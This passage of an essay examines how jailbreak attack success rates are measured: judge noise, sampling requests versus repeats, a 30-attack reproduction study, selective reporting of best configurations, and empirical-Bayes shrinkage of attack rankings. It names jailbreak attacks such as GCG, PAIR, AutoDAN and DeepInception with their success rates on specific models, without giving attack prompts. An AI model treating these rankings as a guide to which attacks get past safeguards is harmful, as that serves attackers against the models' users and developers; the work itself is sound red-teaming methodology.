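The paper is inconsistent about the number of requests. An appendix gives 1,000, which would make 5,000 results per score. Ten is more plausible, because JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, according to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026). The ASRs quoted in the text (96%, 80%, 86% and 32%) are also all multiples of 2%, as expected if ten requests and five seeds give 50 results. A score of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points with 50 independent results and 0.6 points with 5,000.

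The order of the attacks also stayed the same from seed to seed. But every seed used the same ten requests, so this doesn't show that the order would hold on different requests.

### Does a single verdict inflate the score?

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates an attack's success by 12 to 24 points, but whether that is right depends on the quantity being estimated.

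Suppose the judge has probability p of calling a particular response harmful. The response's average score is p under the single-verdict rule and, if the verdicts are independent, p¹⁰ under the ten-verdict rule. With p = 0.5, these averages are 0.5 and about 0.001. The ten-verdict average is lower unless p is 0 or 1, however many requests there are. Monteuuis and colleagues derive the same expression in an appendix but still describe the difference as a bias in the single-verdict score.

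One of their examples shows how this differs from random error. In it, a judge always calls seven of ten responses harmful and calls the other three harmful half the time. With one verdict per response, the ASR averages 85% but can land anywhere from 70% to 100% by chance. The ten-verdict rule gives 70% almost every time. The 15-point difference between 85% and 70% comes from the change in the rule.

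In this study, the judge caused the entire drop. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature (how random a language model's output is) to 0, both rules gave identical scores. Raising it to 1.0 lowered the ten-verdict scores by 15 to 54 points. Crescendo's score fell the most, from 86% to 32%. The paper's introduction describes the 54 points as an inflation of the single-verdict score, but its results section describes them as a fall in the ten-verdict score.

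The stricter rule guards against counting a response that the judge calls harmful only half the time, which may not be harmful. But it also throws out real successes. A judge that recognizes a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Averaging the ten verdicts would reduce the noise without changing the estimand. Neither approach can reveal a mistake that the judge makes consistently. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating repeated scores from one judge as a measure of how much judges differ.

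The order of the attacks could easily have changed too. If one attack has a 60% chance of success on every request, and another always succeeds on half of the requests and never on the rest, the first leads by 60% to 50% under the single-verdict rule but trails by 0.6% to 50% under the ten-verdict rule.

A real winner's curse can arise earlier, while the attack is searching for a prompt that works. If the search stops at the first harmful verdict, that verdict was probably somewhat lucky. Suppose the candidate prompts have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. A prompt with twice the chance is twice as likely to stop the search, so the chosen prompts have an average chance of two-thirds. A paper that counted the stopping verdict would report every chosen prompt as a success, but a fresh verdict would confirm only 67% of them. Monteuuis and colleagues judged the chosen prompts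 again before calculating their single-verdict scores, so their 12 to 24 points don't measure this effect.

### More requests or more responses?

An ASR can be lucky in its requests or in the responses to them. Let p now be an attack's chance of success on a given request with one response. If a test has n requests, drawn at random, and K responses to each, the variance of the average score is

Var(score) = Var(p) / n + E[p(1 − p)] / (nK)

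where E means the average over all requests. The term with Var(p) is there because some requests are easier than others, and a sample may contain too many easy ones. The other term is there because the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Extra responses reduce only the response term, while extra requests reduce both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise.

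If the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(p) is 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The formula then gives these standard errors:

| Requests | Responses per request | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.2 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

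Spreading 1,000 responses over 1,000 requests instead of 100 halves the standard error. With 100 requests, the standard error can't fall below 2.9 points, no matter how many repeats are run. Ten requests with five responses each, roughly the design that Monteuuis and colleagues used, would have a standard error of 10.8 points.

How much repeats help depends on how far requests differ in difficulty. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured this for three attacks, two models and two judges, with 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests. They described the spread of p with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average of p is α / (α + β), and α = β = 1 gives the even spread used above. The variance of p is

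Var(p) = m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1)

where m is the average. A single response has a total variance of m(1 − m), so the share that comes from differences between requests is 1 / (α + β + 1). For the even spread, it is one-third.

In the 12 fits that Feng and colleagues report, this share runs from about 6% to 62%. Taking ten responses per request instead of one reduces the standard error by only 19% when the share is 62%. When the share is 6%, the reduction is 61%, almost as much as the 68% from testing ten times as many requests. The Beta curve passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 cases. Feng and colleagues attribute the three failures partly to an excess of requests on which the attack almost always failed or almost always succeeded. They caution that the fitted values describe one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge.

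The share equals the correlation between the outcomes of two independent attempts on the same requests, so it can be measured without assuming a particular curve. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran one attack repeatedly on Vicuna-7B and found a correlation of 0.62 between runs, which means more than a third of the variance was luck within requests.

Much of that luck may come from a minority of borderline requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, with no attack applied, to four models. At a temperature of 1.0, between 13% and 24% of the requests got different labels across five seeds, depending on the model. The range was still 5% to 12% at a temperature of 0, partly because the judge was inconsistent. On Llama 3.1 8B, labels were by far the least stable for requests involving copyrighted text and hardly varied for those about self-harm.

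This suggests using repeats where they matter. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested a method that stops repeating an item once its estimate is precise or stable enough. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned repeats, the method removed 57% to 97% of the trials and led to equivalent overall conclusions. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between repeated runs to calculate tighter error bars. On a programming benchmark, these error bars were typically 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling at the same cost.

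With a fixed number of responses, a tester can best estimate average ASR by collecting one response each to as many requests as possible. But one response per request isn't enough to measure how the chance of success varies between requests, and best-of-K scores depend on that variation. In a simulation, Feng and colleagues found that about five to ten attempts per request worked best for estimating it. Once a tester has used every available request, repeating them is also the only way to collect more responses.

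### Why shared requests help a comparison

A ranking depends on the differences between scores. If attacks A and B face the same n requests, with K responses each, the variance of the difference is

Var(pA − pB) / n + (E[pA(1 − pA)] + E[pB(1 − pB)]) / (nK)

As in the ten-attack example, most of the error from an unusually easy or hard set of requests cancels. Some error remains because some requests favor A and others favor B. The luck in individual responses does not cancel, because each attack gets its own responses.

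Suppose A and B have the same chance of success as each other on every request, and that chance is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 across requests. With one response per request and a separate set of 100 requests for each attack, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 7.1 points. If both attacks use the same 100 requests, it is 5.8 points. With ten responses per request, these figures fall to 4.5 and 1.8 points. Testing 1,000 shared requests once each would also give 1.8 points, so in this case ten responses per request reduce the error as much as ten times as many requests. New requests reduce it more than repeats do if the attacks succeed on different requests.

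Wang found a similar result when comparing language models on questions with right and wrong answers. Once two models had answered the same questions, random variation in their responses was usually a larger source of error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an ordinary test on separate questions would need a gap of about 11 points to find a significant difference between two models scoring around 50%. Using the same questions reduced this gap to 8 points, and also averaging many responses reduced it to between 2 and 4.

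Wang's rule of thumb is that the difference between two models has about the same standard error as one model's score. This corresponds to requests accounting for half of the variance, but in ten of the 12 fits by Feng and colleagues, requests accounted for much less. When they account for 6%, using the same requests for both attacks reduces the standard error of a one-shot difference by only 3%, even if exactly the same requests are difficult for both. The correlation of 0.5 in the ten-attack example may therefore be too high for many attacks, unless testers average several responses per request.

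### What changes when somebody repeats a test

Repeating a test can mean different things, and the least demanding repeat changes only the seed. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the attack had an ASR of 74% on 100 requests. Given the correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs on those requests should typically differ by 3.8 points. If the second run used 100 new requests, the typical difference would be 6.2 points.

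Researchers often change the requests without intending to. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists papers that used subsets of 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, and notes that in many papers the researchers say little about how they chose the subset.

Changing the judge can move a score more than repeating the test with the same judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used three judges to analyze 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between repeats of the same judgment accounted for less than 0.5%. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), which used a benchmark of conversations, scores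 also varied more between judges than between repeated responses for all five models. But *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with detailed scoring criteria, found slightly more variation between repeated runs than between judges.

Beyer and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which those studies did not. They compared two common judges on more than five million responses and found differences of up to 25 points for particular attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on 6,442 human-labeled responses from adversarial tests.

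The software can change too. Beyer and colleagues tested GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable versions of the code and settings, and its ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Some of that range could be sampling noise, since a score near 77% has a standard error of 4.2 points on 100 requests. The lowest score came from a compressed copy of the model, while the original scored 77% at otherwise identical settings. A developer's update could change a model much more than compression does.

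Each of these changes gives the winner another chance to lose an advantage. An attack may have come first because it had favorable requests, lucky responses and a judge that happened to suit it. A repeat with new seeds removes only the luck in the responses. The prediction formula for repeat scores extends to this case:

expected repeat lead = first lead × (variance of what stays the same / total variance)

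The variances here are between the attacks' scores, and the sources of variation are unrelated to each other. Anything that stays fixed when an attack is run again counts as part of its true value, as a judge's bias does.

Suppose an attack leads the group average by 10 points, and the true ASRs have a standard deviation of 5 points. Each attack was tested on its own 100 requests, with one response per request and success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Assume the judge, the implementation and the model version each shift attacks' scores by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 3 points. These three values are only for illustration.

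| What the repeat changes | Expected lead |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 points |
| Seed | 7.8 points |
| Seed and requests | 6.8 points |
| Seed, requests and judge | 5.6 points |
| Seed, requests, judge and implementation | 4.4 points |
| Seed, requests, judge, implementation and model version | 3.2 points |

A developer who wants to know which attack works best on the current version of its model has no reason to change the model, and can expect a lead of 4.4 points. Someone choosing an attack for future versions should expect a lead of 3.2 points.

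Error bars that reflect only repeated runs can therefore be far too narrow. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard for models that carry out tasks on a computer. Its published intervals reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and the software that runs the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

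## Thirty published jailbreak attacks tested again

Monteuuis and colleagues reran their own code and changed only the seed. Having other researchers rebuild and run an attack is a harder test of its published score. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for 30 attacks from 26 papers. They used AI agents to read each paper, write a program for the attack and check the program against a written plan. The agents had the original code as well as the paper for 22 of the attacks, and only the paper for the other eight.

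Fang and colleagues then ran each attack with the same requests, target model and attack settings as its paper, and with the same judge where feasible. If a paper reported several results, they took the setting with the most recent GPT model in its main table. Matching settings can be difficult because, as Chouldechova and colleagues found in a literature review, papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the accompanying code.

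On average, the new ASR was 0.26 percentage points above the published one. Individual scores moved much more, from a fall of 16 points for ISA to a rise of 20 for SATA-MLM. Ignoring direction, the average change was 5.9 points. That figure and the others below are calculated from the published and reproduced rates in Fang and colleagues' paper, except where the text credits a number to them.

Three of the printed differences disagree with the rates beside them. QueryAttack rose by 1.8 points, not 1.2, RTS-Attack fell by 4.2, not 2.2, and TrojFill fell by 9.5, not 6.3. The rates are probably right, because they give the paper's average of +0.26, while the printed differences give +0.41. (The printed differences also give an average absolute change of 5.7 points instead of 5.9.)

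### High scores fell and low scores rose

| Published ASR | Attacks | Average published | Average on re-test | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 8 | 97% | 96% | −1.2 points |
| 90% to under 95% | 7 | 93% | 87% | −5.5 points |
| 75% to under 90% | 8 | 84% | 86% | +2.2 points |
| Under 75% | 7 | 61% | 66% | +5.5 points |

The 15 attacks with a published ASR of 90% or more fell by 3.2 points on average, and the other 15 rose by 3.7. These changes nearly cancel, so the overall average change can be close to zero even if the top scores are inflated.

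The straight line that best predicts the re-test from the published score is

expected re-test ASR = 84.3 + 0.74 × (published ASR − 84.0)

An attack published at 95% should therefore score about 92% when tested again, and one published at 60% should score about 66%. Individual results typically fall about 7 points from the line, so the line predicts the average of a group much better than the score of one attack.

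The line applies only to re-tests on the same model. Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models with one judge. In the matched re-tests, TAP had scored 86% on GPT-4o and AIM had scored 88% on GPT-4, but both scored 0% on the later GPT-5.1.

### How much luck alone would explain

The slope is 0.74, with a standard error of 0.09. If each attack's true ASR stayed the same and only luck changed, the slope would equal the reliability of the published scores. Estimating that reliability requires the number of requests per test, which is not in the results table. But 17 of the 30 re-test scores are multiples of 2%, as a test with 50 requests would produce, and 50 is a reasonable guess for the published tests too.

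With 50 requests per attack, the error variance of the published scores would average about 22.7 squared points. Their total variance is 237, so their reliability would be 1 − 22.7/237, or about 0.90. With 100 requests per attack, the reliability would be 0.95. The actual slope is 1.8 standard errors below 0.90, so luck alone is an unlikely but possible explanation.

Luck should also have had less effect than this calculation assumes. The expected slope of 0.90 is for a re-test on fresh requests, but Fang and colleagues used the same collections as the original papers, and probably many of the same requests. An attack that had benefited from easy requests would have benefited again. If the choice of requests accounted for half of the error variance and both tests used the same requests, the expected slope would be 0.95.

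The spread of the scores gives another clue. Luck of the same size in both tests would leave the scores as spread out on the re-test as before, because new errors replace the old ones. Here the standard deviation fell from 15.4 to 13.5 points. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.85, not far below the 0.90 that luck would produce, so much of the extra flattening comes from the narrower spread. (A decrease this small could itself be due to chance, with a p-value of about 0.2.)

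Most of the narrowing comes from a single paper. SATA-MLM and SATA-ELP, two versions of one attack, had published scores of 68% and 48%, which rose by 20.0 and 16.4 points when tested again. Without them, the slope is 0.85 and the standard deviation barely changes, from 13.9 to 13.5 points. Luck alone would then produce a slope of 0.89, which is well within the margin of error. The two SATA scores have such a large effect because few of the 30 attacks had low published scores.

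### Ceilings, judges and better code

The 100% ceiling on ASR can't explain the whole pattern, because low scores rose. Attacks near the ceiling do have more room to fall than to rise, but if that explained their falls, the highest scores should have fallen the most. The eight attacks published at 95% or more fell by only 1.2 points, while the seven between 90% and 95% fell by 5.5, although they had at least five points of room to rise. Six of those seven fell. With so few attacks, the difference between the two groups is only suggestive, at 1.9 times its standard error.

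A less accurate judge on the re-test could produce a slope below 1 by shrinking the gaps between expected scores. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o when the original judge was unavailable or impractical. According to their table, it replaced human judges for three attacks, AIM, TRIAL and HILL, whose scores changed by −6.0, +2.0 and −4.2 points. Without these attacks the slope is 0.75, so replacing the human judges had almost no effect on the pattern. A judge listed only as "GPT-4" could still have been a different version from the one in the original test.

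The SATA gains most likely came from better programming. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest gain to stronger retries and other reliability improvements, which reduced invalid responses and early refusals. If so, the original score came from a less reliable version of the attack, and the rise was not regression to the mean after an unlucky result.

To show how much implementation matters, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks from the papers alone and again with the official code. Having the code raised the average ASR from 66.5% to 86.3%. The original papers reported an average of 77.0%. One attack, GTA, gained 48.6 points with the code. Chance would hardly ever produce a gain that large, so two teams can get very different results from what they believe is the same attack.

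Even the choice of AI agents affected the results. ReNeLLM's published ASR was 58.9%, and Fang and colleagues got 72.4%. They also rebuilt the attack with five altered versions of their system, in which they replaced an agent's underlying model or removed an agent. These versions scored between 54% and 66%, averaging 59.6%, close to the published figure. The altered systems may have been worse at reconstructing the attack. Still, the 13.5-point rise depends on which system rebuilt the attack, and a reader who saw only the main table would attribute it to ReNeLLM itself.

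Fang and colleagues checked whether some of the programs followed the original methods. They compared four programs with the official code on eight criteria, and all four passed, though three had small discrepancies. For another attack, Past-Tense, they ran the original and the rebuilt version on three requests. Both succeeded on the same two and failed on the third. In the slides for a conference talk, they describe these checks as "not an exhaustive trace proof for all 30 modules".

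### Reporting the best configuration

Most attacks have settings that a researcher must choose, and a paper may report only the configuration that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, compared the best configuration with the average. They ran nine configurations of PAIR and 36 of another attack, bijection learning, on 100 requests. On Mistral-7B, the best PAIR configuration had a success rate of 69%, and the average was 39.7%. For bijection learning, the best was 81% and the average was 15.9%.

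These gaps come mostly from which configurations the researchers chose to include in each average, not from luck. Maple and colleagues included PAIR configurations with one, two and three rounds of attack, and the scores rose with the number of rounds. The three configurations with three rounds averaged 59%, so allowing fewer rounds accounts for most of the 29-point gap. The average for bijection learning includes many settings that never or almost never worked, which a competent attacker would avoid.

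Maple and colleagues also counted the requests on which at least one configuration succeeded. For PAIR with three rounds on Mistral-7B, these made up 88% of requests, compared with 69% for the best configuration alone. They conclude that different configurations succeed on different requests, and that a defender who tests only the best one will miss some dangerous cases. But trying three configurations also gives the attack three chances. If the results had been independent, the published scores of 53%, 55% and 69% would have combined to 93%. Running the best configuration three times might have found many of the same additional successes.

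If a re-test uses the same configuration as the original paper, as Fang and colleagues tried to do, the configuration should keep any real advantage and lose only the part of its lead that came from luck. Suppose a team tests three configurations, each with a true ASR of 90%, on separate sets of 50 requests. The best score will average 93.5%, or 96% with ten configurations. The attacks published at 90% or more fell by an average of 3.2 points, about what selecting the best of three equally good configurations would produce.

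This doesn't prove that the original teams selected lucky configurations. Maple and colleagues give examples of selective reporting but don't estimate how common it is. In one example, the CodeAttack paper reports results for three ways of encoding a request but gives only a single best-case number in its abstract. Another team might then treat that number as the attack's typical performance. A team might also compare its own carefully tuned attack with just one configuration of an older one, in which case part of the new attack's lead may come from the extra tuning.

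Selective reporting should also have made the 30 scores fall on average, since it inflates the published results but not the re-tests. They rose slightly instead. Improvements in the code may have offset a fall, and Fang and colleagues also had a rule that raised the re-test average.

### A second chance only for low scores

If a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below its published ASR, Fang and colleagues had another AI agent look for the cause, revise the program and run it again. They kept the revised version if it scored at least as high as the first. They did not do this for attacks that scored far above their published ASR. The table marks six attacks that were sent for revision: Past-Tense, AIR, SCP, TRIAL, TrojFill and ISA. Four others finished more than 10 points above their published ASR: ReNeLLM, JailExpert and the two versions of SATA.

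Mistakes in rebuilding an attack can lower or raise its score. A missing default or an error in the retry logic can easily make a working attack fail, and Fang and colleagues think such mistakes caused most of the shortfalls, so it is reasonable to look harder at low scores. But a rebuilt attack might also score too high because it makes more attempts than the original or uses a more lenient judge. Reviewing only the low scores leaves these errors in place.

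According to Fang and colleagues, the repair step reduced the six attacks' average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. That 8.6-point improvement raises the average of all 30 attacks by 8.6 × 6/30, or 1.7 points, so without the repair step the overall average would have been about 1.5 points below the published scores. The final rates in the table give the six attacks a remaining shortfall of 5.7 points instead of 7.6, which would put the unrepaired average about 1.8 points below. With either figure, the repair step accounts for the small average gain.

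The repair step also reduced the drop in the top attacks' scores. Of the six repaired attacks, three had published scores of 90% or more, and all but ISA improved. If those five improved equally, the scores of the top 15 attacks would have fallen by 5 or 6 points without the repair step, and those of the other 15 would have risen by about 2.

Some of the improvement may have been regression to the mean. Suppose an attack has a true ASR of 80% and a published ASR of 82%, but scores 70% on its first re-test through bad luck. It qualifies for repair, and a second run on new requests would be expected to score 80% even if the agent changed nothing. The procedure would count that recovery as a successful repair, but if the second score were lower, it would keep the first.

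But luck probably didn't cause most of the six shortfalls. With 50 separate requests in each test and no real change in any attack, the difference between two scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. About two of the 30 attacks would then fall more than 10 points short by chance, with an average shortfall of 13 points. Six did, with an average of 16. Fang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by also rerunning the unrevised programs.

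In *PIXJAIL*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a two-sided version of the rule when they rebuilt 11 attacks on image generators. Their system reviews any attack whose score is too far above or below the published one, and keeps the revision if its score is at least as close as the original's. They report an average error of 2.1% and a median error of 0%.

This rule doesn't favor high scores, but it pulls every re-test toward the published number, even if that number was inflated. The small errors are therefore weak evidence that the original scores were accurate. If the median refers to the size of the errors, at least six of the 11 attacks matched their published scores exactly or almost exactly. If an attack has a true ASR of 80%, two independent tests of 100 requests each would give the same score only about 7% of the time. Matches are much more likely when scores are at 0% or 100%,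 and reusing saved prompts or random seeds would also make them more likely. But researchers re-testing attacks to detect inflated scores should finalize their code before anyone compares the new scores with the published ones.

### Attacks that may be missing

The average would also be too favorable if Fang and colleagues had left out attacks they could not reproduce. They included only text attacks that had published results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench and did not need access to a model's internals, which excludes methods such as GCG. None of these restrictions depends on whether a reproduction succeeded. But Fang and colleagues do not report in the paper or the slides how many attacks they tried to reproduce, so it is unclear whether the 30 include every attempt.

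The table includes some poor results. SCP finished 11.8 points below its published score and ISA 16 points below. But none of the 30 attacks failed completely, although GTA lost nearly half of its successes when the agents worked without the official code. An attack with an incomplete description and no public code could easily do as badly, and a team might blame its own software and not report the result.

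A few missing failures would change the overall average more than all the repairs do. Adding one attack that fell 40 points short would lower the average from +0.26 to −1.0 points, and adding five such attacks would lower it to −5.5.

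## Baseball batting averages and how to shrink a score

Fang and colleagues had two scores for each of the 30 attacks, which is enough to calculate how far the extreme scores moved toward the middle. A tester usually has only one set of scores and must use it to estimate how far each score would move on a re-test. The best-known demonstration of how to do this uses baseball.

In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the batting averages of 18 major league players, taken when each had batted 45 times in the 1970 season, to predict their averages over the rest of the season. Each player batted about 370 more times on average. A batting average is the share of at-bats that end in a hit, so it is the same kind of number as an ASR. Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente because he was an unusually good hitter and they expected their method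 to work less well for such a player. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* had listed with exactly 45 at-bats in either of two issues.

The obvious prediction is that each player will go on hitting as he has so far. Efron and Morris compared it with the James–Stein formula, which moves every score toward the group average:

estimate = average + (1 − (k − 3)σ² / S) × (score − average)

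The shrinkage factor is (k − 3)σ² / S, where k is the number of scores, σ² is the noise variance of one score, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and their average. Efron and Morris transformed the batting averages so that each had a noise variance of about 1. The shrinkage factor was then 0.791, so each player's estimate kept only 20.9% of his score's distance from the average.

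| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Howard | .356 | .281 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

The four early leaders had averaged .367. The formula predicted .284 for them, and they hit .286. Across all 18 players, the total squared error on the transformed scale was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. The shrunken prediction was closer for 15 players and further off for three, including Clemente, although for him the two errors were nearly equal.

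Most of the improvement came from moving the predictions toward the group average. Predicting that average for every player would have given a total error of about 5.7. Keeping a fifth of each player's deviation from it, as the formula did, reduced the error only slightly more. The error fell by 71% in this case, but Efron and Morris picked examples in which they expected the method to work well, and they warn that "blind application of these methods would gain little in most instances". The statistician John Tukey had suggested in 1972 that reductions in practice would not exceed 10%.

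### Why the other players' scores help

Clemente's hits affect the prediction for Munson because all 18 players' averages together give some idea of how much luck there is in the group, which Munson's average alone can't show. After 45 at-bats, chance alone gives a batting average a standard error of about 66 points (.300 is 300 points). The 18 averages had a standard deviation of 70 points, so true differences in ability can't have contributed much to the spread.

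Suppose every score keeps a fraction c of its distance from the average, and let τ² be the variance of the true values. If the average itself is accurate, the mean squared error of the estimates is

c²σ² + (1 − c)²τ²

The first term is the noise that remains, and the second is the error from pulling good and bad players together. Using the raw scores (c = 1) gives an error of σ². Reducing c to 0.99 removes about 2% of the noise term and adds only a ten-thousandth of τ², so a little shrinkage nearly always helps. The best choice of c is the reliability, τ² / (σ² + τ²), which reduces the error to the reliability times σ². James–Stein is therefore the formula given earlier for predicting a repeat score, with the reliability estimated from the scores.

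The k − 3 allows for the error in that estimate. The usual variance of the scores is S / (k − 1), but with few scores it is often too small by chance, and dividing by it would shrink the scores too far on average. For the 18 players, using k − 1 would have kept only about 10% of each deviation instead of 21%.

None of this explains why the method startled statisticians. The argument so far assumes that c is close to its best value, which depends on the unknown true values. Yet Charles Stein proved in 1955 that one can always improve on separate averages when estimating three or more quantities, a result whose later development Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, review. Efron gives a short proof in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a chapter of a later textbook. For scores shrunk toward their own average, the result is

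expected total squared error = kσ² − (k − 3)²σ⁴ × E(1/S)

The raw scores have an expected total error of kσ². The subtracted term is positive whenever there are at least four scores, whatever the true values are. The theorem requires independent, normally distributed errors with the same known variance, though Efron notes that the benefit depends little on the exact distribution.

The theorem guarantees a lower total error, but not a lower error for each player. Efron simulated ten quantities, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one outlier with a true value of 4.00. Shrinkage reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the other nine quantities, but it nearly doubled the error for the outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04. This is a problem for ranking attacks because the outlier may be the attack that matters most.

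### Eight attacks on Qwen3

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior distribution, which describes how the true values vary before anyone looks at a particular score. Empirical Bayes estimates that distribution from the scores. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, calls this "borrowing strength from the ensemble". The procedure needs only the scores and the number of requests behind each, so it can be applied to a published table.

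The scores below come from the comparison of eight attacks by Nguyen and colleagues, for Qwen3-8B under the language-model judge.

| Attack | Successes out of 50 | Score | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 25 | 50% | 48.1% |
| AutoDAN | 23 | 46% | 44.4% |
| PAP | 18 | 36% | 35.1% |
| GCG | 14 | 28% | 27.7% |
| PAIR | 10 | 20% | 20.2% |
| Rewriting | 2 | 4% | 5.4% |
| ICA | 1 | 2% | 3.5% |
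| Low-resource languages | 0 | 0% | 1.7% |

The first step is to estimate the noise in the scores. A score of p on 50 requests has an estimated noise variance of p(1 − p)/50. The average over the eight attacks is 28.7 squared percentage points, which gives a standard error of 5.4 points.

The scores average 23.25% and have a variance of 398.8 squared points. Subtracting the noise variance leaves about 370 for the true values, a standard deviation of 19 points. The reliability is 370/398.8, or 0.93, so each attack's estimate keeps 93% of its score's distance from the average. DeepInception's score of 50% shrinks to 23.25 + 0.93 × 26.75, or about 48%.

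Other versions of the calculation give similar answers. The James–Stein formula keeps 95% of each score's distance from the mean and gives DeepInception an estimate of 48.6%. Another version computes a separate reliability for each attack from its own noise variance. A score of 50% is noisier than average, so DeepInception's reliability drops to 0.88 and its estimate to 46.8%. But this version treats the score of 0% as free of noise, because p(1 − p) is zero, and leaves it unchanged. That score should also move toward the mean, because an attack with a true ASR of 5% would fail on all 50 requests about 8% of the time.

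Shrinkage keeps 93% of each attack's distance from the average but only 21% of each baseball player's, even though 50 requests is close to 45 at-bats. The noise is also similar, at 5 to 7 percentage points, but the true values are more spread out among the attacks. The hitters are all good enough for the major leagues, whereas some of these attacks work on about half the requests and others almost never work. The 0.93 may be slightly too low, because the attacks shared their requests, which makes the noise that separates them smaller than this calculation assumes.

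First place is unresolved despite the ranking's reliability of 0.93. DeepInception beat AutoDAN by two requests, a 4-point gap that is only 0.4 times its standard error if the attacks' results are independent. The published counts don't show which requests each attack succeeded on, and overlap could make the comparison more precise. But even in the most favorable case, where DeepInception succeeded on all 23 requests that AutoDAN did, the attacks would differ on only two requests. Two equally good attacks would split those 2–0 in DeepInception's favor a quarter of the time.

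The reliability is high mainly because of the gap between the attacks that work and the three at the bottom. Without those three, it falls to 0.72. The reliability of a whole table therefore gives little guidance about the order of neighboring attacks.

### Successes as counts

The James–Stein formula treats scores as continuous numbers with bell-shaped errors, which is a poor description of zero successes in 50. The beta-binomial model works directly with the counts. It assumes that each attack's number of successes follows a binomial distribution and that the true ASRs follow a Beta distribution, the family of curves that Feng and colleagues used for differences between requests. The estimate is then

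(α + successes) / (α + β + requests)

where α and β are the parameters of the Beta curve. Matching the curve to the average and variance of the eight scores gives α = 0.89 and β = 2.93. This has the same effect as adding 3.8 imaginary requests to each attack's test, 0.9 of them successful. The reliability is 50 / (50 + 3.8), again 0.93, and all eight estimates agree with the table to within a tenth of a point.

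The model also gives a 95% interval for each true ASR, and DeepInception's runs from about 35% to 61%. DeepInception scored exactly 50%, but the chance that its true ASR is above 50% is only about 39%. If the attacks' errors are independent, DeepInception has about a 63% chance of being the best of the eight, AutoDAN 33% and PAP 4%. If the errors are positively correlated because the attacks share requests, DeepInception's lead over AutoDAN would be somewhat more believable.

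These intervals treat α and β as known, although both are estimated from only eight scores. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a correction for this. The correction hardly matters for DeepInception, because its score moves so little. For Clemente, it widens the interval from roughly .23–.36 to .20–.39.

If the model describes the group correctly, the top-ranked attack's shrunken score needs no further reduction for having ranked first. It is already the expected true ASR of any attack with the same observed score, regardless of how the other attacks ranked.

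The Beta curve is still an assumption. Real attacks might form two clusters, one near zero and one around 40%, with few in between. A formula named after Maurice Tweedie avoids having to choose a shape for the true values, and Bradley Efron proposed it in 2011 as a correction for selection bias. If z is a score and f(z) is the density of the observed scores, then for normal errors

expected true value = z + σ² × (slope of log f at z)

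Above the peak of the distribution, higher scores are rarer, so the slope is negative and the estimate moves down, while below the peak it moves up. If the observed scores follow a bell curve with variance σ² + τ², the slope is −(z − average)/(σ² + τ²), and the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage. But if the scores have a second cluster at the top, they move toward that cluster instead of the overall average.

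Testers need only the observed scores to use it, but they need a lot of them, because the slope of a density is much harder to estimate than a variance. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes its use in genetics, where researchers estimate the effects of variants across the whole genome and sort the results into narrow bins to find the density. Eight attacks are far too few to estimate a density this way. Xu and colleagues also avoid assuming a shape, but they do so by resampling the test items.

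### What happens to a truly exceptional attack

Clemente really was exceptional, and the formula predicted .290 when he went on to hit .346. It could likewise underestimate a new attack that is far better than its rivals.

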